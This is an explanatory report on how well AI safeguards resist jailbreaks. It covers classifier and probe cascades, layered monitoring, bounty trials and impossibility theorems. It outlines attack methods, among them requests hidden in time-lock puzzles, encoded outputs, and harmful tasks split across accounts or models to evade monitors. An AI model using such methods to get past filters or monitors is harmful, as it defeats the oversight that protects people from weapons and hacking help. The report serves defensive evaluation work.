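The probe needed two adjustments to work well. First, training averages the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger it. Second, Anthropic's training method gives the most weight to the points where the score is highest. This matters because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. A simple probe would learn to score harmless openings as partly suspicious, but the weighting means the probe can score the opening low and raise the score when something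 harmful appears. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table shows how compute use and refusals changed from one design to the next.

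| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system costs 3.5% as much as the old classifiers. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7% with the old ones. Cost is therefore a much weaker reason to leave classifiers out.

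The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 test, in which the increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance. In the newer comparison, the first-generation system refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was just under a third. The final design refused slightly more than the two before it, though it used far less compute and had the fewest serious breaks in human red-teaming.

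### Why several layers are harder to beat

Gleave said that his team can usually jailbreak the model itself, but that it is harder to stop the model from describing the harmful task in its written reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Evading every layer at once is harder than breaking one, because the prompt has to pass the input filter and still make the model comply, without either the reasoning or the answer revealing the attack.

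If Gleave could have only one defence, he would choose a monitor that reads the whole transcript, with the model forced to reason before it answers. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which also makes the reasoning easier to monitor. Timm and colleagues add that an attacker may have less control over the reasoning than over the answer, because users don't see the reasoning and the developer has no need to train the model to follow users' instructions about its style.

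Layers of defense add more protection when they fail on different attacks. Suppose a system has four layers and each misses one attack in ten. One attack in 10,000 gets past all four if the misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if every layer misses the same attacks.

Gleave warned that probes tie a system's defences together, because the probe and the model rely on the same activations. But in Anthropic's tests, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers. Both could be right, because Anthropic used recorded attacks that nobody had designed to defeat a probe. An attacker who set out to change the activations might get the model to comply and lower the probe's score in one step.

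Attacks that avoid the classifiers also used to make the model's answers worse. When Anthropic tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, and they advise developers not to rely on the loss.

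### Blocking borderline requests

A developer who doubts that a classifier will catch every disguised request can add a safety margin. The classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks any that reach a threshold set by the developer. Suppose a dangerous request would score 95 out of 100, but a jailbreak lowers its score to 60. A system with a threshold of 70 would let it through. Lowering the threshold to 40 would stop it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. A developer can also create a margin by blocking whole topics close to the dangerous ones.

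Under the wide margin that Anthropic chose for Claude Fable 5 at its launch, the system passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this would happen in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic above, but users clearly noticed the difference. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to the weaker model.

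By August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work in virology and toxicology. Such a large cut suggests that most of the blocked questions had been harmless.

A wide margin is harder to maintain in cybersecurity. Gleave pointed out that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's control of a computer, is not very different from writing an ordinary operating system driver. AI companies also earn much of their money from programming, so a wide margin would block a lot of paying customers' work.

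Anthropic widened the margin anyway for Fable 5.1 in September, because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) accepts that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses, but expects fewer false alarms than Fable 5 produced at launch. Anthropic also decided to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Organisations whose work falls inside the margin can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos through verification programmes for biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

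### Repairs after a break

Some jailbreaks will get through, so developers also try to quickly fix the weaknesses they exploit. After the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the jailbreak technique that led to the shutdown. The model was back by July 1, and the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

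Patching a known jailbreak is fast, but it is little evidence that the model resists related techniques. Developers tend to patch the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak, and the idea behind it can still work in a new form. Timm and colleagues therefore usually adapted the public jailbreaks they collected for their tests instead of copying them.

A developer can also close the attacker's account, but Gleave thinks this does little at present because resellers sell new ones cheaply. Anthropic bars people in China from opening Claude accounts, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one. He suggested requiring a minimum deposit, so that attackers would lose money with each ban and ordinary users would not have to prove their identity.

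### Leaving dangerous material out

All these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. If the developer instead removes the dangerous material from the training data, a jailbreak can extract less, and the protection can last even after the developer publishes the weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from training because it planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws.

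| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and an attacker could download DeepSeek's model, which did better. There are two likely reasons for the small effect. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so cuts to the new material could not remove what K3 had already learned. And a model that becomes much better at programming will probably become better at hacking too, even if it never sees an example of an attack.

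Removal may work better in biology, which depends more on specific facts. Gleave is optimistic about filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. He thinks filtering hasn't spread because pretraining is the most expensive stage and nobody wants to interfere with it. Experiments are affordable, though. He estimated that FAR.AI could train a close copy of one of Nvidia's smaller models for about $100,000, and a model with 120 billion parameters for about $2 million.

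### How the newest models compare

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues prepared in July 2026, tested four leading models with the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives minimum estimates of the search costs for the two strongest models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
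|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. FAR.AI's automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people had checked. At that rate, a jailbreak that obtained 90% of the answers would score about 69%, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which tend to be the most effective against well-defended systems. For this reason, FAR.AI calls the test a minimum standard.

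Even so, the gap between the models is too large for measurement errors to explain, and it seems to come mostly from developers' effort. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies had been improving their systems for about a year before FAR.AI's test. Targeted work can also make weaker models more resistant. An expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, though the newer model did no better in the other fields. Gleave suggested that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and because the line between safe and dangerous requests is clearer there than in chemistry.

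More recent figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often a single attempt obtains forbidden help. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these rates:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, about 50 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. A single success is still far from a universal jailbreak, so a model with a rate like this can still come through FAR.AI's test unbroken.

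Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less serious ones. The UK AI Security Institute's record of breaking every model, which Davies described, includes work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both from 2025, so it doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would resist attack. Gleave estimated in mid-2026 that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

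That is a large change from the ten minutes that Davies's team once needed, and it has changed Gleave's mind. Gleave, a co-author of Howe and colleagues' study, spent most of a decade doubting that anyone would solve the problem. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one task, preventing a model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many messages. An attacker can fool an image classifier with a change too small to see, but to get this kind of help, an attacker has to make the model produce thousands of coherent tokens without setting off any monitor. He is less hopeful about requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses.

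Gleave's optimism doesn't extend to models with public weights. FAR.AI tests every leading model of this kind and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. If all American developers adopted the best available safeguards, he expects that the remaining misuse would move to these models, most of which come from China.

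## Is complete resistance impossible in principle?

Attackers have broken nearly every model so far, but that doesn't prove that a perfect defence is impossible. Several groups have tried to prove that it is. Each of their theorems depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

The best-known theorem, from *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concerns a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the speed requirement realistic because a large filter would cost more and keep users waiting.

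The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These hide a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computing. In the usual version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If you start with 2 and square it 1,000 times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 55 each time, you get 31. Someone who doesn't know the factors of 55 has to do the squarings one after another. The person who set the puzzle knows that 55 is 5 × 11, so they can get the same answer in four squarings. Real puzzles use a number so large that nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. Cryptographers believe there is no other shortcut, but they haven't proved it.

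In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, which then looks like a string of random digits. Writing any prompt involves some arbitrary choices, and the attacker uses the digits to make them, so the prompt looks like any other. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. The model has enough time, so it recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

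Ordinary models don't do this. Ball and colleagues had to construct one that does, and proved only that such a model can exist. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), they conceded that the model's behaviour may be "contrived". They argue that one example is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter, such as a regulator, can't see inside the models and needs a filter that works for all of them. This is a fair objection to a filter imposed from outside, but a developer only needs one that works for its own model.

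The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. Still, the gap in computing power can matter in practice. The article describes how Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the theorem, exploited the gap in a much simpler way to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Fairoze said they "didn't really use any actual cryptography."

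Ball and colleagues' experiments provide weaker support. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past one public filter, Llama Guard 2, and 79% got past another. But Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, which makes it larger than two of the three models it was guarding, so a lack of computing power probably doesn't explain its mistakes. The researchers came closer to what the theorem describes when they disguised the prompts so that a reader had to decode them. Between 66% and 88% of these got past Llama Guard 2.

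The theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model, and how the developer would make the filter safe. One answer is that a classifier only gives a verdict, so an attacker who fools it still has to get the model to help. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe. Because such filters can require very little compute, the theorem doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability.

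### Filtering the answers

A developer can also filter the model's output. Ball and colleagues proved a second theorem, on the limits of such filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It covers harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognise from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, and detailed weapons instructions are presumably closer to that case.

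In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who has the model encode its answer so that only the attacker can decode it. Any text could then stand for something harmful, so a filter that judges meaning would have to allow everything or nothing. This argument assumes that the model encodes reliably and that the system releases text its filter can't read. A developer could block such text, but that would make the system somewhat less useful.

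Glukhov and colleagues also applied Rice's theorem to filters that judge code. The theorem implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. They note that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

### Models that can still give harmful answers

Other proofs concern the model itself. Safety training usually makes harmful answers rare without eliminating them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that this isn't enough if the model is a mixture of two components:

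*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *P* gives the probability of each text the model might produce, *P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly *e* to the power *β*, where *β* measures how much the two components differ.

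Suppose training has reduced *α* to one in a billion, and *β* is 10. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 22,000. After one sentence the bad component is still very unlikely, after two its odds are about 1 to 2, and after three they are more than 10,000 to 1 in its favour. If training had made *α* another billion times smaller, the attacker would need only two more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues estimated similar values for Llama 2, an old and fairly small model, and found that about three sentences were enough to change its behaviour. But they tested attitudes, such as agreeableness, and not detailed help with a dangerous project. They also built the prompts using a retrained copy of the model, which outsiders usually can't make if the weights are private.

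The proof fails if *α* is zero. Training alone is unlikely to make it zero, since a language model gives almost any text some small probability. However, the theorem requires a component that behaves badly after every prompt, which is a stronger condition than producing an occasional harmful sentence. A model that had never learned the relevant virology might adopt a hostile tone and still give useless instructions.

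In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. Under their definition, a query jailbreaks the model if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold *p*. The threshold should be very small because an attacker can ask repeatedly.

Su and colleagues assume that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, and that by rewording the query an attacker can shift the model's probabilities a certain distance towards them. The attacker then finds a jailbreak with a probability of at least

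1 − *γ*(1 − *Φ*)

where 1 − *Φ* is roughly the share of all possible sets of answer probabilities that are safely out of the attacker's reach, and *γ* measures how strongly training has concentrated the model there. If 1% are out of reach and training has made them 20 times as likely as they would be by chance, the attacker succeeds at least 80% of the time. If training has made them 100 times as likely, the guarantee falls to zero. Su and colleagues titled the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it promises nothing about a model that training has pushed firmly into the safe region. It also takes for granted how far rewording can shift the model, which is what a red team tries to find out.

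More recently, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat a prompt as a point in the continuous space of numbers that a model uses to represent text. They look for small movements that preserve the prompt's harmful meaning, as the model interprets it, but shift the model from refusing towards answering. Some parts of the architecture contribute to these movements except under special mathematical conditions. The layers that would have to cancel these contributions also produce the model's helpful answers, so removing the weakness is at odds with keeping the model useful. This trade-off holds only under their assumptions about how the model represents harm. An attacker also has to type real words, and a given movement may not correspond to any.

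These three results describe a model on its own. If the system also has an output classifier, the attacker needs a harmful answer that the classifier misses, and such answers may be far rarer.

On the positive side, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) showed in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* how to limit risk without recognising harmful outputs. Their algorithm combines several models and either produces an answer or abstains. The intuition comes from the median. Suppose five models give a harmful answer probabilities of 90%, 80%, 0.1%, 0% and 0%. The average is 34%, but the median is 0.1%, so two bad models can't make the answer likely.

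The guarantee holds only if enough of the models are safe and their answers overlap. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining often and for becoming much weaker when an attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that never abstains. A jailbreak that worked on most of the models would defeat the guarantee. That could easily happen with similar models, since a jailbreak for one version of DeepSeek's model worked unchanged on the next.

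### The same request from different people

A security engineer and a criminal might ask, in the same words, how to exploit a software flaw. A filter that uses only the text has to treat them alike. Making the filter more capable wouldn't help, because the difference between the two people isn't in the text. Both could explain why they are asking, but the criminal could give a false reason.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes checking who the user is. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release it only to users with the right credentials, for example a confirmed post at a research institution. Anthropic similarly reserves Mythos for approved organisations. The "solve" in the title is too strong, because a user with valid credentials may still intend harm, and a thief can use a stolen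 account. Wybitul also acknowledges that the scheme would reduce privacy and make access unequal.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

An attacker may be able to work out a forbidden answer from permitted ones. In the school from the earlier example, suppose an exam question asks for the area of a plot made up of a rectangle and a triangle. A pupil asks the homework assistant for the area of a rectangle, then separately for the area of a triangle, and adds them. Both are ordinary homework questions, so even a filter that never made a mistake would allow both answers, and the pupil would have the exam answer without jailbreaking the assistant.

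Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compared this approach with a standard automated jailbreak. An attacking model tried to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry with help from a larger, protected model, and the researchers measured how much more confident the attacking model became in the right answers. Splitting the questions helped more than jailbreaking in all four comparisons, clearly in three, and triggered the filters less often.

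They also proved that limiting what attackers can learn in this way limits what honest users can learn. One of their defences randomly withholds answers. If an answer could reveal one unit of dangerous information and the limit is 0.2 units, the system gives only 20% of such answers, so honest users lose 80% of the benefit. If the same limit has to cover ten independent answers, the system can give only 2% of them.

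Attackers can also divide a harmful task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless steps to a strong, well-protected model and the easy but harmful ones to a weak, unprotected model. The combination produced hacking scripts and other harmful material far more often than either model alone. A strong model could therefore do the difficult part of a harmful task even if it passed every jailbreak test.

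Researchers have begun to build tests of whether AI agents will carry out a harmful task when it is split into steps that each look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces 253 such tasks, each with about six steps, and uses three separate models to check that each step looks harmless on its own.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested the approach on 491 programming tasks with unauthorised aims and ran the resulting code only in a sealed environment. Two commercial models refused every task when asked directly. A smaller model that didn't refuse then split up the tasks, sent the parts separately to a protected service and assembled the answers. This worked for 262 tasks, or 53%, none of which the smaller model could complete alone. The other tasks failed because the code or its assembly didn't work.

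If a company can link all of an attacker's requests, it can refuse the last part. But attackers can use several accounts that the company can't connect. Sun and colleagues calculated the best that any monitor could then do. Blocking one necessary part is enough to stop a task. If the attacker's request for that part looks just like other people's, though, a monitor that blocks it half the time has to block theirs half the time too. Without retries, the lowest attack success rate any monitor can achieve is

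max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *B* is the number of harmless requests it blocks and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In one version of the test, 91 tasks had 365 parts between them, with one harmless request for each part. Stopping every task meant blocking 91 of those 365 harmless requests, or 25%.

A monitor can do better if ordinary users keep long-standing accounts and attackers arrive on new ones, but this advantage disappears once attackers can retry. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring methods, allowing each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every method either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On kinds of task new to the methods, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

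Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs some further protection, such as reliably linking accounts, making new accounts expensive, or controlling how people use the answers. Gleave's suggested deposit would make new accounts more expensive.

These were all programming tasks, where an attacker can run the assembled code to see whether it works. Splitting up a biological weapons project may be much harder, particularly for a novice who doesn't know what the parts are. A wide safety margin would also block some of the parts, but it would block more of the legitimate research too.

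### Why a jailbreak can exist and still be hard to find

Many useful protections can be broken in principle. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, one of which decrypts the message. But at a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years. People trust the cipher because the search would take so long, even though they know a working key exists. Ball and colleagues rely on the same idea, since anyone with enough time can solve a time-lock puzzle. Glukhov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* that security practitioners often face "unsolvable" problems and manage them with access controls and monitoring.

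The comparison with ciphers is limited because nobody can calculate how much work it would take to find a jailbreak. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that models are so unpredictable that protection against jailbreaks can only be empirical and "permits no security proofs". Kalai and colleagues' guarantee is a partial exception. For a single model, a new technique could suddenly make a difficult search easy.

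The impossibility theorems don't establish how much effort a jailbreak takes either. Wolf and colleagues come closest, with a formula for the length of the jailbreak prompt, but its values are unknown for today's protected systems. The theorems also don't explain why FAR.AI's search broke Grok 4.5 with so little effort but failed to break Claude Fable 5.

The results apply only to the strongest of the three meanings of "robust", that no jailbreak exists. They show that neither an external filter that uses little compute nor training that only makes harmful answers rare can guarantee this in general, though they don't prove that every model has a jailbreak. Nobody has another method that can guarantee it, and experts judged that the US government's demand in 2026 could not be met. A developer can still truthfully report that nobody found a jailbreak with a stated amount of effort.

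A jailbreak can still take more effort than it is worth, but an attacker will choose the easiest route, which may not be a jailbreak. If breaking the safeguards takes 100 hours and splitting the task into requests the model will answer takes 20, the safeguards add only 20 hours of work, and a test that looks only for jailbreaks would overstate the protection fivefold.

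## What have long trials found, and what does survival prove?

Since nobody can calculate how hard a jailbreak is to find, developers pay people to look for one. The largest trials have involved hundreds of people and thousands of attacker-hours. Their results depend heavily on what the organisers counted as a break, and a trial without any breaks is weaker evidence of resistance than its length suggests.

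### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

In Anthropic's first bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. But they were attacking prototype classifiers, which Anthropic admitted might not have been practical to deploy. In its announcement, the company described the prototype's over-refusal as high but gave no figure.

This makes the clean result less impressive, because a system that refuses many ordinary chemistry questions will also refuse many attacks. Anthropic found that a later version with fewer refusals resisted attacks about as well, but it based this on computer-generated prompts rather than another two months of human effort.

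In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

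Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another jailbreak borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for several questions. The other two entrants used methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. In a 2026 summary, Anthropic attributes the universal jailbreak to the bounty, but it originally reported that the jailbreak came from this public demonstration.

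Anthropic reports 339 participants, which is also the number who passed the first level. The count therefore seems to leave out anyone who tried that level and failed. Passing it meant obtaining at least one answer that the system should have withheld, so a trial that counted narrow jailbreaks would have recorded hundreds of them.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have watched for users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

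### Trials of the newer classifiers

In spring 2025, Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000, and in May it moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. The announcement (Anthropic, 2025) contains no results. Anthropic may have included them in January 2026, when it published its second-generation classifiers along with trials that covered both models.

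The published trials used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, Anthropic had a model list the important details in an unguarded model's answer. An attacker's answer passed if it scored at least half as well against this list as the unguarded model's answer did. An attack that passed on at least six questions counted as a serious break, and one that passed on all eight counted as a universal jailbreak. The top prize was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the trial.

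| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Serious breaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last of these systems, and the one serious break took its finder 30 hours. Anthropic calls this the strongest of the four results. But one break is too few to distinguish the last system from the one before it. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the first generation's rate, that chance would be about 12%.

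The three newer designs together had eight serious breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first generation's rate. This is better evidence of progress, but the comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through the series.

The bounty produced no universal jailbreaks for the third system, but Anthropic says in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The trial of 569,000 queries had missed weaknesses that other people could find.

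Anthropic also learned during these trials that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. A trial that finds no jailbreaks is therefore evidence only about the system as set up for the trial, and a mistake in the public version could still make it vulnerable.

### OpenAI, the UK institute and Gray Swan

OpenAI has run a series of bounties on biological and chemical misuse. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set a ten-level challenge for ChatGPT Agent in July, and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) did the same for GPT-5 in September. Both models were already in public use, so neither bounty could have been a condition for release.

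OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The following April, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming application.

In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announces these changes but doesn't report how many people took part in earlier rounds, how long they spent or whether anyone won. Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. A prize that skilled people have tried and failed to win is good evidence of security, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

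The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two models released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and a model counted as broken once the team found a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. The team broke the first model in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

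This is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort, but the figure comes from only one search per model. If someone had thought of the right idea in the second hour, the increase would have been about twelvefold. The figure also depends on which models are compared, since Davies reported that the latest models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

Gray Swan, the security company whose single-attempt success rates appear above, runs the newest public contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, with a focus on AI agents. Gray Swan has held 19 public competitions and uses attacks from them in its regular tests. It has collected 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

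### How much a clean trial rules out

Suppose that attackers find breaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The chance of finding none in *n* hours is then

*e*^(−*λn*)

If the true rate were one break per 1,000 hours, a trial of 3,000 hours would produce three breaks on average and none about 5% of the time (*e*^(−3)). At any higher rate, a clean trial would be less likely. Statisticians therefore call one break per 1,000 hours the 95% upper bound after 3,000 clean hours. In general, the bound after *n* clean hours is about 3/*n* breaks per hour, which is known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the rule in 1983.

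Anthropic's first bounty is thus consistent with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The 1,736 hours of testing on its newest system also produced no universal jailbreak, which is consistent with a rate of up to one per 580 hours.

Participants in the public demonstration found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. Those in the bounty found none, but there would have been a 44% chance of that result even if the bounty's prototype had been just as easy to break. The difference between the two trials could therefore easily be luck.

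Stronger claims soon require very large trials. The table assumes that 500 people each spend 20 hours a week attacking the model, or 10,000 hours a week in total.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean hours needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one break per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | about 2 days |
| Less than one break per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Less than one break per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 30 weeks |

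The last trial would be a hundred times as large as Anthropic's bounty. If it had even one break, the upper bound would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the organisers would need about 474,000 hours in all, or 47 weeks, to support the same claim.

Even then, attackers might soon break the model. If they spent 10,000 hours a week on it after release and succeeded once per 100,000 hours, they would break it every ten weeks on average.

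The definition of a break can matter as much as the length of the trial. If only the universal jailbreak counts as a break, the demonstration had one per 3,700 hours, with an upper bound of one per 780 hours. If everyone who got all eight answers counts, it had one per 925 hours, with an upper bound of one per 404 hours. The higher rate is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who wants those eight answers and doesn't care how many prompts it takes, and the lower rate to the risk that somebody will publish a technique others can apply to new questions.

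### How long a clean record is likely to last

An upper bound on the rate doesn't give the chance that a model will survive further attack. Calculating that requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the trial. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely. After *t* clean hours, the probability density of the rate *λ* is then

*t* *e*^(−*λt*)

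This favours low rates, and does so more strongly the longer the trial has lasted. For any given rate, the chance of *s* more clean hours is *e*^(−*λs*). Averaging this over all the rates, weighted by how plausible the trial has made them, gives

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

A system that has survived 3,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 3,000 (*s* = *t*) and a 1/11, or about 9%, chance of surviving another 30,000 (*s* = 10*t*). A 95% chance of surviving some future period requires a trial 19 times as long as that period.

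Suppose a model must survive a 30-day public trial before release. If it passes and then stays in service for a year, with people attacking it as hard as before, the formula gives it only a 30/395 chance, or about 8%, of getting through the year unbroken.

Software engineers studied this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if a failure-free record is the only evidence about a program, it has only about an even chance of running as long again without failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software, for which the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000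 years on one computer. Aviation regulators instead rely largely on rules for how companies design and check such software.

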